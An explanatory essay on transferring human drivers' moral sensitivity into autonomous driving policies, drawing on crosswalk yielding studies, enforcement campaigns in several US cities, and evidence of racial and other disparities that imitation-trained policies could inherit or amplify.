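# Whether human drivers' moral reasoning or learned habits can be transferred into autonomous driving policies

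## What it would mean to transfer a driver's moral sensitivity

An autonomous vehicle is a car that can drive itself. Software called the driving policy uses data from the car's sensors to choose a path and speed. Human drivers make the same choices, guided partly by concern for other people. They slow down near children, leave room for cyclists and stop for someone who wants to cross, though not reliably. Researchers and companies have tried to build a similar concern into driving policies by recording how people drive, asking people how a car ought to behave, or writing rules.

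Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb beside a marked crossing with no traffic light. A car approaches at 50 km/h, and another follows close behind it. The first driver can brake to let the pedestrian cross, losing a few seconds and taking some risk of being hit from behind, or can drive on and leave the pedestrian to wait for a gap.

### Habit, judgement and norm at one crossing

Field counts suggest that most drivers would drive on without yielding. *Exploratory Analysis of Driver Yielding at Low-Speed, Uncontrolled Crosswalks in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* covered 20 intersections in autumn 2016, on two-lane roads with limits of 25 or 30 mph (40 or 48 km/h). Drivers yielded in 60 of 364 opportunities (16%), and the rate at individual intersections ranged from zero to 60%.

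*Driver Approach Speed and Its Impact on Driver Yielding to Pedestrian Behavior* (2014) reports higher figures from a staged experiment in Boston, led by Tom Bertulis, in which a pedestrian stepped into the road 100 times at each of nine marked crossings. Drivers yielded in 75% of trials on a street where traffic moved at 20 mph and in 17% where it moved at 37 mph. Streetsblog California's *Drivers Much More Likely to Yield to Pedestrians on 20 MPH Streets* (2015) gives a rate of around 40% at 30 mph, which is close to 50 km/h. That rate is probably too high for the encounter above, because a person who steps out puts more pressure on drivers to yield than one who stands and waits.

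The car behind seems to matter too, though the evidence is less consistent. *Event-Based Modeling of Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Crosswalks* (Schroeder and Rouphail, 2010) found that drivers at two crossings in North Carolina were less likely to yield at higher speeds and when they travelled in platoons (close groups of vehicles). A larger study of 27 crossings in three states, *Empirically-Based Performance Assessment and Simulation of Pedestrian Behavior at Unsignalized Crossings*, found that slow-moving platoons made yielding more likely. The first finding is the better guide at 50 km/h, but a platoon is not quite the same as one car close behind.

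All of this describes driving habit, meaning what drivers regularly do in a kind of situation, usually without deliberating. Moral judgement, meaning what people say a driver or vehicle ought to do, differs from habit here. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus service. They found broad support for the principles that such vehicles should not take risks to save time and should protect all road users equally. At the crossing, those principles favour stopping. However, workshop participants wanted the vehicle always to obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents preferred it to break a rule where that would avoid an injury. This disagreement could matter if a second car is close behind, because someone who puts the rule first brakes regardless, while someone who puts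 least harm first checks the mirror.

A traffic norm is what law or shared expectation requires of drivers, whether or not they comply. In Britain, the norm at a zebra crossing depends on whether the pedestrian has moved onto it. The Highway Code rule reprinted in *Zebra and parallel crossings* says drivers "should" give way to people waiting and "MUST" give way once someone has moved onto the crossing. The Code uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice. Which?'s *New 2022 Highway Code changes* (2022) lists the advice about waiting pedestrians among that year's changes. The matching rule for pedestrians, reprinted in *Zebra crossings*, warns that traffic need not stop until someone has moved onto the crossing. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Zebra Crossing Light* draws a similar distinction. It also addresses the traffic behind, by instructing drivers to signal to others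 that they intend to slow down or stop.

So the choice of source matters even before the choice of training method. A policy that copied Milwaukee drivers would usually drive past the pedestrian. One that followed the principles Reed and colleagues collected would stop, unless the car behind made stopping dangerous. One that observed only the British legal duty could keep going until the pedestrian stepped onto the crossing.

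### Noticing and reasoning

The psychologist James Rest defined moral sensitivity as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the different responses open to one. He made it the first of four components of moral action, before reasoning (deciding which response is most justified), motivation, and character. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviewed tests of moral sensitivity and found that they differed in what they measured. Some covered only the recognition of a moral issue, while others added an emotional response or the importance a person gives to the issue. The emotional version is hard to apply to a car. A workable definition for driving keeps recognition and adds conduct, so that moral sensitivity means noticing that someone's safety or fair claim is at stake in a traffic situation and responding to it.

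A person can be good at reasoning about moral issues but poor at noticing them. Jordan reports only a moderate relation between the two abilities. In a test for dental students, the correlation between sensitivity and reasoning scores was 0.51 among freshmen, but 0.24 and not statistically significant among juniors. The juniors scored higher on sensitivity than the freshmen, and a separate study found that teaching media ethics raised sensitivity, which is some evidence that people learn it. However, the two year groups may differ in other ways, and neither study measured driving. Routine may also reduce sensitivity. Jordan describes a recall coordinator at Ford who reviewed photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, voted against a recall, and later described how his concern for human life had faded in the job.

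A driver approaching the crossing has hardly any time to reason. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second. If the driver takes one second to react and brakes firmly but comfortably at 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 41 metres to stop. A driver who first notices the pedestrian from 50 metres away therefore has a little over half a second to decide. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes experiments in which time pressure pushed people from deliberate towards intuitive decisions, although they were answering hypothetical dilemmas, not driving.

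Most of a driver's response therefore has to be ready in advance, which is why people often discuss transfer in terms of habit. But a driver who brakes at the same crossing every morning without looking has a habit without sensitivity. Sensitivity lets a driver respond on a street they have never seen, where they have no habit tied to the place. They might ease off the accelerator, for example, because they notice an old man at the kerb looking across to the far side.

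### How a driving policy acquires its behaviour

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives the usual mathematical definition of a policy, written π, as a function that maps each situation to a probability for every available action. At the crossing, the situation includes the positions and speeds of both cars and the pedestrian, and the actions include holding speed and slowing to a stop. In the paper's own system, the policy picks a target speed and a sideways position, and simpler controllers work the steering, accelerator and brakes to reach them.

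Imitation learning trains the policy to choose the actions that human drivers chose in recorded situations. Training adjusts π to make this sum as small as possible over all the recordings:

−Σ log π(human action | situation)

The sum is large when the policy gave a low probability to what the human did. Suppose the Milwaukee counts were the training data and the policy could not distinguish the 364 opportunities. If it yields with probability p, the sum is −60 log p − 304 log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 60/p = 304/(1 − p), so p = 60/364, or 16%. With any number of actions, the best fit gives each action a probability equal to the frequency with which humans chose it. The sum gives the 60 yields no extra weight for being better than the 304 times a driver carried on. The trained policy would never yield if it always took its most probable action.

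Real recordings let a policy tell situations apart, so it would learn how often drivers respond in a given way in each kind of encounter it can recognise. That helps where drivers vary their behaviour for good reasons, such as a wet road. But the policy would also copy any variation that has bad reasons, a problem separate from the technical ways imitation can fail.

Reinforcement learning can train a driving policy without recordings of human drivers. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to choose those that earn more numerical reward over time. A designer might award points for progress and deduct them for collisions or for making a pedestrian wait, and the sizes of these rewards and penalties largely determine whether the car yields. Researchers call it self-play when copies of one policy train by driving among each other.

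Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to estimate the reward they appear to pursue. If drivers regularly give up four seconds to let somebody cross, they seem to value that person's crossing at four seconds or more of their own time. A driving policy can then use the estimated reward in situations the recordings never covered, although the estimate still comes from drivers' habits.

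A reward model instead learns from people's judgements of driving. Developers show people pairs of driving clips, ask which is better, and fit a function that predicts the answers. They then train the policy to score well on that function. Raters may approve of driving that they fail to achieve themselves.

Engineers can also write requirements directly, as limits the car may not cross or as penalties it must keep low. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Its formulas score each manoeuvre from 0 to 1 on behalf of a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver, and the car plans again when a score falls below a set threshold. People can inspect the values in written rules, but whoever writes the rules must specify things drivers never spell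 out, such as how near the kerb a person must stand to count as waiting at the crossing.

### Ordinary encounters and forced choices

Public discussion of ethics in self-driving cars long centred on forced choices, in which a crash is certain and the car must pick a victim, as in the online survey called the Moral Machine. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against that emphasis in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. When he joined engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre, he was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. He came to think the question was hard, because what people do there by feel is difficult to engineer, and the answer then applies to every car that runs the software. As he puts it, "Algorithms become policy." The answer also trades safety against speed. Above walking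 pace, no car can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants all traffic to move that slowly.

Himmelreich also questions whether forced choices make sense as engineering problems. They require an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to select who gets hurt, and he suspects that the two seldom occur together. A car that can still steer and brake can often avoid the crash, and a car that has failed badly enough to make the crash certain may have no choice left. This objection is not conclusive, because a car whose brakes fail while its steering still works could meet both conditions, and Himmelreich himself accepts that even rare cases will occur over enough miles. The stronger objection is that forced choices stipulate their outcomes, while a driver at a crossing must judge how likely it is that the pedestrian will step out or that the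 car behind will not stop.

Other researchers also focus on ordinary driving. Li and Okhrin count following distances and yielding among the everyday ethical decisions that together determine public safety. *Morality on the road*, a study of moral judgement in low-stakes traffic situations, opens with a parent who is running ten minutes late and meets a yellow light on a deserted road. This focus is also practical for transfer, because recorded driving contains many encounters at crossings for a policy to learn from and almost no cases where a driver had to choose whom to hit.

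### What would count as success

The simplest standard is whether the policy does what human drivers did in the same situations. Researchers can easily check this by comparing yielding rates or measuring how far the car's path strays from the recorded one. This is a weak moral standard, because a policy that matched drivers in Milwaukee would fail to yield to five in six waiting pedestrians.

A more demanding standard is that the policy should respond to the same changes as a morally sensitive driver, even on a street that was not in its training data. If the adult at the kerb were a small child, the road were wet, or the following car were closer, the driver would adjust, and the policy should adjust in the same direction. Its behaviour should not change if the only difference is the pedestrian's skin colour. Suryana and colleagues use a related idea from the philosophy of automation, the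 tracking condition, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, including pedestrians and policymakers. A policy can meet the more demanding standard without matching human yielding rates, and it can fail while yielding more often than people do, for instance by stopping for everyone who stands near a kerb, including those waiting for a bus.

The remaining standard is that the car should behave better than the drivers it learned from. In Smithsonian magazine, Himmelreich argues that self-driving cars should drive more safely and more fairly than people, whose decisions to yield vary with a pedestrian's age, race and income, and that having cars imitate drivers "isn't a solution". If he is right, success has to be measured against judgement or norms rather than recorded habit, because the aim is to depart from that habit. People also disagree about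 whose judgement should count. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in traffic simulations, describes proposals for a "hybrid" method that combines laypeople's intuitions with experts' judgement.

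## Teaching drivers to yield: Miami Beach, Gainesville, Ann Arbor and Saint Paul

If drivers learn to yield, someone should be able to teach them. Ron Van Houten, a psychologist at Western Michigan University, has been trying to since the 1980s. He and Louis Malenfant ran a programme of police enforcement, publicity and road signs in small Canadian cities. Versions of it followed in Miami Beach and Gainesville in Florida, Ann Arbor in Michigan, and Saint Paul in Minnesota.

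### How the programmes worked

The Gainesville programme shows the method in most detail. Van Houten, Malenfant and colleagues (2013), in *High-Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance With Pedestrian Right-of-Way Laws*, describe how they chose twelve marked crossings without traffic lights or stop signs. They assigned six at random to receive police enforcement and kept the other six for comparison. At each crossing a research assistant played the pedestrian, placing one foot in the road and waiting. Every assistant followed the same script, so bolder pedestrians could not explain a rise in yielding. (The script also sets aside how yielding varies with who is crossing.)

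The observers needed a rule for which drivers to count, since a car ten metres away cannot stop whatever its driver wants. They used the formula by which traffic engineers time a yellow light:

y = t + v / (2a + 2Gg)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed limit, a is a safe rate of braking, G is the slope of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying y, which is a time, by v gives the shortest distance from the crossing at which a driver can still stop safely. For the car at 50 km/h discussed earlier, on a level road, that distance is about 41 metres. The team marked the point with a cone or a painted line. They scored drivers who had not reached it when the pedestrian's foot came down as either yielding or failing to yield. They counted drivers already past it only if they yielded, which slightly inflates the yielding rate in every phase.

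Observers first counted yielding drivers for several weeks without enforcement to establish a baseline, then continued all year in sets of 20 staged crossings. They did not count at a crossing while police were working there, so the figures do not simply reflect drivers reacting to officers at the roadside.

The police ran four two-week waves of enforcement in 2010. A plain-clothes officer crossed the street following the same script, colleagues stopped drivers who failed to yield, and a roadside board displayed the reason for the stops. In the first wave, officers gave 1,177 warnings and ticketed only flagrant violations. In the next three waves, they wrote 182, 153 and 66 tickets. Schools sent flyers home to parents, and the police bought radio advertisements. The city also put up signs on busy roads showing the percentage of drivers who had yielded the week before and the highest percentage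 so far.

### What each city measured

Miami Beach had the simplest programme. Van Houten and Malenfant (2004), in *Effects of a Driver Enforcement Program on Yielding to Pedestrians*, started enforcement on one main road and moved it to a second a week later. Yielding rose on each road after enforcement began there, and the gains lasted a year with little further policing. The staggered start makes coincidence less likely. However, Van Houten and colleagues later described the increase as modest and attributed it to a single wave of enforcement without a publicity campaign.

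In Gainesville, yielding rose from 31.5% to 66.0% at the enforced crossings and from 36.7% to 58.5% at the six unenforced ones. The original report gave a final figure of 62.0% for the enforced crossings, but that average left out a university crossing where about 86% of drivers had yielded from the start. Excluding that crossing from the baseline too gives a rise from about 21% to 62%.

*The Effects of High Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance to Pedestrian Stop* (Van Houten, Oh and Dixon, 2018) describes a repeat of the programme in Ann Arbor, a city of similar size where winter interrupts enforcement. Over five waves, police gave 1,658 warnings and 844 tickets. Each ticket carried a $140 fine, according to the local radio station WEMU. The share of drivers stopping rose from 28.5% to 65.2% at enforced crossings and from 34.2% to 53% at unenforced ones. Two of the enforced crossings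 showed little or no increase until the feedback signs went up. The comparison between enforced and unenforced crossings is less clean than in Gainesville because three of the unenforced crossings received new signs in the roadway during the final phase.

*Evaluation of Sustained Enforcement, Education, and Engineering Measures on Pedestrian Crossings* (Morris, Craig and Van Houten, 2019) reports an initial yielding rate of 32% across 16 crossings in Saint Paul. After four waves of enforcement, with feedback signs and low-cost engineering changes, yielding peaked at 78% at enforced crossings and 61% at untreated ones. Comparing these peaks with averages from the other cities probably overstates the programme's relative effect.

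*Improving Driver Yielding to Pedestrians at Intersections*, from the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT), describes a later study in the same area. In 2021 researchers installed feedback signs and engineering changes, such as crossing signs and temporary refuge islands, in Saint Paul and Minneapolis. They had also planned police enforcement, but dropped it because of the political climate around policing. The figures below are for crossings without traffic lights.

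| Programme | Police enforcement | Enforced or treated crossings | Comparison crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville, 2010 | Yes | 31.5% → 66.0% | 36.7% → 58.5% |
| Ann Arbor, 2017–18 | Yes | 28.5% → 65.2% | 34.2% → 53% |
| Saint Paul, 2018 | Yes | 32% (all sites) → up to 78% | 32% (all sites) → up to 61% |
| Saint Paul, 2021 | No | 48.1% → 65.5% | 35.1% → 31.4% |
| Minneapolis, 2021 | No | 19.8% → 38% | 26% → 24.9% |

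### Fear, habit or a change of mind

The designers of these programmes believed that people obey a traffic law when they think the police may catch and fine them, so they used roadside boards and radio advertisements to make that seem likely. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* fits this theory. It predicts that drivers will yield to a group of more than 8 people at the kerb where there are enforcement cameras, but only to more than 24 where there are none. The 2021 results also fit, since yielding did not spread to untreated crossings when no police were involved, but other factors may have contributed. The pandemic may have made driving riskier, and one Minneapolis feedback sign displayed a yielding rate of 25%, which implies that most drivers do not stop.

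Fear explains the Gainesville results less well. Yielding at the enforced crossings rose by 13 percentage points in the first wave, when officers gave almost only warnings, although the warnings came with notice that tickets would follow. Across four rounds of interviews, drivers' views of how strictly the police enforced the law did not change significantly. The survey is weak evidence, because the number of interviews fell from 453 to 46, and 13% of the first group said they had seen feedback signs that did not yet exist.

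Gainesville police wrote 401 tickets for failing to yield in 2010, 12 in 2011 and 22 in 2012. They wrote 131 in 2013, mostly at one crossing near a high school, and 11 in 2014. Yet drivers yielded more often in late 2014 than at the end of the campaign. Drivers may still fear tickets after the police have largely stopped writing them, but four years is a long time for that fear to last on its own.

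Habit would explain why drivers kept yielding after the ticketing ended. Drivers who have stopped often enough at a crossing may keep stopping there without thinking about a fine. But a habit tied to particular crossings would not explain why yielding also rose at crossings where the police did nothing. That would take a more general habit, such as stopping whenever someone steps onto any marked crossing, or drivers copying one another. Van Houten and his colleagues suggest that copying became important once most drivers yielded, because other drivers can easily see a car stop.

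Drivers may also have changed their view of what pedestrians are owed, but the evidence is thin. Among Gainesville drivers who thought they knew the law, the share who mentioned stopping or yielding rose from 79% to 100%, though only 44 people gave the final answers. The rise suggests that drivers learned the norm, but it does not show whether they agreed with it, and the interviewers did not ask whether a pedestrian deserves to go first.

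### Spread to other crossings and persistence after four years

The gap between the two groups is the most reliable result because the researchers assigned crossings at random. Yielding rose about 13 points more at enforced crossings than at unenforced ones in Gainesville, and about 18 points more in Ann Arbor. A citywide trend should have affected both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Chance could account for some of it, since each group had only six crossings.

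The gains at unenforced crossings, about 22 points in Gainesville and 19 in Ann Arbor, are harder to interpret. Drivers may have carried what they learned from one crossing to another, or yielding may have been rising anyway. In Gainesville, the unenforced crossings nearest to an enforced one improved fastest, with a correlation of −0.88 between distance and improvement. This would be expected if the same drivers used both, but the correlation is based on only six crossings. Even if drivers did carry the change between crossings, the cause could be habit or fear of a ticket, because a driver ticketed on one street may be more careful on the next.

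In late 2014 and early 2015, observers returned to the twelve Gainesville crossings. *The Effect of High-Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance With Pedestrian Right-of-Way Laws* (Van Houten, Malenfant and colleagues, 2017) reports yielding rates of 76.5% at the enforced crossings and 77.0% at the unenforced ones. If the earlier trends had continued, the rates would have been 68.2% and 56.6%.

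Yielding kept rising after the campaign, and it rose most where the police had never worked. At one unenforced crossing, near the police station, yielding had risen from 7% to only 17% during the campaign, but it was 75% in the 2014 counts and 54% in 2015. A norm that kept spreading through the city could explain this pattern. So could a change across the whole region, an alternative the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration raises in *The Effect of High-Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance With Pedestrian Right-of-Way Laws* (2017). The researchers could not rule out a regional change because they had no comparison crossings outside Gainesville.

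Van Houten and colleagues doubt that statewide efforts caused the rise, because Gainesville is fairly isolated and Florida still had the second-highest pedestrian death rate in the country. The second reason is weak, since a state's death rate depends on many things besides yielding. Pedestrian crashes in Gainesville did fall, from an average of 101 a year in 2006–2010 to 83 in 2012–2014, but a regional change could also explain that.

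Results from Saint Paul give some reason to doubt that such gains always last. When researchers returned in 2021, three years after the police campaign, drivers yielded 35.1% of the time at crossings that were to stay untreated and 48.1% at those due for treatment. In the 2018 programme, yielding had started at 32% and, at least briefly, reached 61% without enforcement. The later figures make it hard to assume that the gain became a citywide habit, but they do not prove that it faded, because the two studies chose crossings differently and the later one favoured places with a history of pedestrian crashes.

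The regional explanation matters more for deciding whether to pay for a campaign than for deciding whether yielding is learned. Gainesville made no engineering changes to the twelve crossings between the campaign and the follow-up, yet yielding rose from about a third before the campaign to about three-quarters five years later. Some of the drivers were presumably different people by then, since Gainesville is a university town. But whether they learned from the police, from other drivers or elsewhere in Florida, a change this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers have a fixed willingness to yield.

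### Training drivers to notice

Yielding counts record what drivers do, which depends partly on whether they look towards the kerb. Researchers have separately tested whether new drivers can learn to look. One computer-based course, Risk Awareness and Perception Training, shows trainees a road from above and from the driver's seat. In one example, a truck parked just before a crossing could hide a pedestrian. Trainees mark where a hazard might appear, and the program explains what they missed.

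Pradhan, Pollatsek and colleagues tracked young drivers' eye movements on real roads for *Can Younger Drivers Be Trained to Scan for Information That Will Reduce Their Risk in Roadway Traffic Scenarios That Are Hard to Identify as Hazardous?* (2009). Trained drivers looked towards the critical place in about 64% of the test situations, compared with about 37% for untrained drivers. *Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers Measured on the Open Road* (Taylor and colleagues, 2011) found that trained drivers still anticipated hazards better six to eight months after training.

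It is less clear that training drivers to look for hazards makes them safer. In *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training Program for Novice Teen Drivers*, Thomas and colleagues (2016) followed more than 5,000 newly licensed teenagers in California for a year and found no overall effect of the training on crashes. Trained young men had about 24% fewer crashes than untrained ones, while young women showed no significant change. The result for young men is somewhat uncertain because the effect appeared in only one subgroup.

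These studies support the claim that noticing, which is half of moral sensitivity as defined earlier, can be trained. They provide little evidence about the other half. A driver may scan for hidden pedestrians out of concern for them or to avoid a crash, and the eye movements would look the same.

### Practice and reasons

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, and that lawmakers make citizens good by forming their habits. On this view, a campaign to get drivers to yield at crossings could be a small part of their moral education, even if many at first stop to avoid a ticket.

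Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue to a practical skill such as playing the piano. A skilled person responds quickly and without deliberation but, unlike someone following a routine, keeps adapting to new circumstances. Annas thinks this requires learners to understand what they are doing and to want to improve. Peter Railton puts less weight on explicit understanding. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that emotional responses belong to a learning system that forms expectations about what is good or harmful and corrects them with experience. A driver's unease on seeing a child near the kerb could then reflect a great deal of learning, even if the driver could not explain the feeling.

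A trained response may be mere compliance. Someone who stops because a foot on the crossing has become a cue to brake, or because a ticket costs $140, has followed a norm without grasping why it matters. Aristotle recognized this problem, noting that a person can write something grammatical by chance or at another's prompting. He required that a virtuous person know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. Yielding counts can be some evidence of a settled disposition, but not of why a driver stopped.

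The spread in Gainesville does not answer the objection either. Staged pedestrians made the same gesture at every marked crossing, so a driver could have yielded at all twelve by learning one cue. A better test would change the situation while keeping the reason to stop. A driver who understood why yielding matters should also slow for someone stranded in the middle of a road with no crossing. Railton could accept that as evidence of understanding without asking the driver to explain it. Annas perhaps could too, though she expects a skilled person to be able to give reasons to a learner.

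### What a recording captures

When a driving policy is trained on human behaviour, the result can depend on when that behaviour was recorded. Drivers at the six enforced Gainesville crossings yielded 31.5% of the time before the campaign and 77.5% of the time in late 2014. Under the assumptions of the Milwaukee example, a policy that always took its most probable action would never yield if trained on a recording from before the campaign, and would always yield if trained on one from late 2014.

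Yielding varies as much by location as by date. Before the campaign, drivers yielded 3% of the time at a multilane crossing near Gainesville High School and 86% of the time at the university crossing. A policy might learn to associate such differences with the number of lanes or the speed of traffic. It would have more trouble learning differences caused by local enforcement or by what drivers in a city expect of one another, because a car's sensors record little of either.

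The recording also usually leaves out what taught the drivers to yield, such as a warning they received last month or the other cars they have seen give way. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the actions alone whether a low yielding rate reflects a considered local practice or a habit that a few weeks of enforcement would change. Drivers may continue to learn after the recording ends, but a policy trained on it keeps the old rate until its developers update it. Newer data would not necessarily help, since yielding at the untreated crossings in Saint Paul and Minneapolis fell slightly during 2021.

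## Whom drivers yield to, and whether models inherit the pattern

Yielding rates vary by street and by year, and also between pedestrians at the same crossing. Van Houten's teams kept differences between pedestrians out of their counts, but other researchers have looked for them by having different people follow the same script on the same street. A policy trained on recordings of the same drivers could learn any unequal treatment these researchers find.

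### Staged crossings in Portland and Las Vegas

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014), three Black men and three White men took turns using a marked crossing with no traffic light on a one-way street in downtown Portland, Oregon, in autumn 2013. The men were all in their twenties, of similar height and build, and dressed alike. Each stepped up to the kerb as cars approached, faced the drivers and waited there until one stopped. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than compliance with the law.

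In 88 usable trials, an average of 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a White pedestrian. Black men waited 32% longer than White men on average, 9.79 seconds compared with 7.40. The number of drivers is 168 in the report and 173 in the journal version, *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015).

Most of the gap arose after the first car. The first driver stopped in 55.6% of trials with White pedestrians and 48.8% of trials with Black pedestrians, a difference that could easily be chance. When the first driver did not stop, the second driver also passed in about half of the White men's trials and nearly nine in ten of the Black men's. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may copy the car in front, or use its failure to stop to justify their own. The small number of pedestrians is a weakness, because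 the statistical tests treat the 88 trials as independent even though each man made about 15 of them. One man's hesitant manner could have shifted his group's average.

A second Portland experiment only partly repeated the result. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) added female pedestrians and tested one crossing on Belmont Street before and after the city marked it. Before the change, a driver stopped in 60 of 319 trials, and the team found no clear difference by race or gender. Afterwards, a driver stopped in 396 of 409 trials. The first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones, and for 61% of women and 51% of men. But average waits were nearly the same for every group, and White women had the longest, at 8.79 seconds.

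The Belmont Street team also recorded where cars stopped. The city had painted a line about ten feet before the crossing, and drivers stopped past it in 71% of trials with Black men, compared with 48% with White men. This difference would not show up in a study that recorded only whether drivers yielded. The figures for Black women are less reliable because only one Black woman completed trials at the marked crossing.

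Researchers in Las Vegas had one Black woman and one White woman cross the road in two neighbourhoods. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, both were students of similar height and build who wore jeans and neutral shirts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Study Drivers less likely to brake for African American pedestrians* gives median household incomes of $55,994 in one neighbourhood and $32,884 in the other. Each woman crossed about 34 times in the richer area and 30 times in the poorer one. Observers counted the cars that passed while she waited at the kerb and, separately, those that drove through the crossing while she was in the same half of the road.

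*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) reports that the first car in the nearest lane yielded 70.7% of the time in the poorer neighbourhood and 51.5% of the time in the richer one. At the richer crossing, drivers yielded to the White woman at the kerb 47% of the time and to the Black woman 55%, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017).

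The pattern reversed once the women stepped into the road. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *UNLV Study Finds That Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield* (2017) reports that 20.6% of motorists failed to yield to the Black woman in the crossing, compared with 2.9% for the White woman. Those percentages match 7 and 1 of the 34 crossings each woman made in the richer area. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* notes that the poorer crossing showed no significant racial difference, and that the researchers considered a failure to yield in the roadway the more serious danger. Because the experiment used only one woman of each race, it cannot separate the effect of race from other differences between them, such as walking speed.

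A later Las Vegas experiment recorded 461 drivers at two crossings. KNPR (2020) reports that 28% yielded, and that drivers yielded less often to men and to Black pedestrians. Together, these experiments make it likely that yielding differs by the pedestrian's race. Their results differ on whether the difference appears at the kerb, in the road or in the length of the wait, so they do not support a single figure for its size.

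### Two weeks and five weeks of video in Austin

The Austin study observed ordinary pedestrians instead of staging crossings. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, filmed two intersections in 2024, one beside a highway for 18 days and one on the University of Texas campus for 36 days. Both have separate right-turn lanes with signs requiring drivers to stop or yield for pedestrians. Research assistants coded 20,995 crossings from the video, 3,124 of which involved an encounter with a vehicle.

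The assistants judged each pedestrian's gender, age and skin tone by eye and noted visible signs of housing insecurity, such as a shopping cart, several bags or layered, untidy clothing. They counted a driver as failing to yield if the driver broke a legal duty to give way or did not take reasonable care to avoid someone already in the road. Drivers failed to yield in 368 (13.3%) of the 2,767 encounters with complete records.

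To separate the influences, the team fitted a logit model, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each encounter a score by adding up one coefficient for every feature present, and converts the score to a probability:

P(driver fails to yield) = e^score / (1 + e^score)

The score starts at −2.384, an estimated probability of 8.4%, for a White woman aged 40 or under who crosses legally and alone, outside the morning hours, in front of a non-commercial vehicle, with no signs of housing insecurity. A non-compliant crossing (against the signal or outside the crosswalk) adds 1.210 and raises the probability to about 24%. The table gives the raw failure rates and the average change that Haddad and colleagues attribute to each feature when the others stay the same.

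| Feature of the encounter | Raw failure rate | Rate in comparison group | Adjusted relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant crossing | 34.8% | 12.4% | +150.0% |
| Visible signs of housing insecurity | 39.7% | 12.7% | +112.6% |
| Pedestrian appears over 40 | 23.2% | 11.5% | +84.7% |
| Black or Brown pedestrian | 16.9% or 16.2% | 12.5% | +22.1% |
| Male pedestrian | 14.0% | 12.0% | +21.9% |
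| Crossing in a group | 13.1% | 13.3% | −21.2% |

The changes are relative, so an increase of 22.1% would turn a failure rate of 10% into about 12%. Non-compliant crossing was the strongest predictor, perhaps because drivers do not expect people there and have less time to react, or because some refuse to stop for a person who is breaking the rules. The model already accounts for non-compliant crossing, so it does not explain the other differences. The gap between men and women also widened at night, when drivers were 82% more likely to fail to yield to a man.

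The study has several limitations. For driver behaviour, the team accepted results at an 85% confidence level instead of the usual 95%, although the estimates for skin tone and gender would narrowly pass the stricter test. The housing figure comes from only about 58 encounters. The model also predicts individual encounters poorly. Its adjusted fit is 0.041, where 0 is no better than knowing the overall failure rate and 1 is perfect prediction, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a given driver yields.

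The published model also has no term for the intersection. If drivers yielded less beside the highway than on campus, and more unhoused or older people crossed by the highway, some of that difference would appear in the model as an effect of housing status or age. The staged experiments avoid this problem because everyone crossed the same street. Their results on race agree with Austin's, and the Milwaukee count described earlier found something similar, so location is unlikely to account for the whole racial difference.

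### Would a car trained on the footage do the same?

Chandra Bhat, who led the Austin project, thinks that a driverless car trained on such footage would repeat the pattern. Wolman (2025), in *Unyielding Bias*, quotes him as predicting that it "would yield less to people with darker skin", to men and to people who look unhoused. Neither Wolman nor the team's own papers report training such a car.

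An example with invented figures shows when the prediction holds. Suppose drivers yield to people in group A 60% of the time and to people in group B 40% of the time, in encounters that are otherwise identical and equally common. A policy trained by imitation will learn those two frequencies if it can tell the groups apart. If the car then chooses at random in proportion to those frequencies, it reproduces the drivers' pattern. If it always takes the most likely action, it yields to everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

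A policy that cannot detect a person's group learns a single yielding rate of 50% and treats everyone alike. But it can often detect something correlated with the group. Suppose 80% of people in group B wear a work jacket and only 20% in group A do. Drivers in the recordings then yield to people in work jackets 44% of the time and to others 56% of the time, even if the jacket itself makes no difference to them, so the policy learns to respond to the jacket.

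| Policy (invented figures) | Yields to A | Yields to B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the group, samples from learned frequencies | 60% | 40% |
| Detects the group, always takes the likeliest action | 100% | 0% |
| Detects neither group nor jacket, samples | 50% | 50% |
| Detects only the jacket, samples | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Detects only the jacket, always takes the likeliest action | 80% | 20% |

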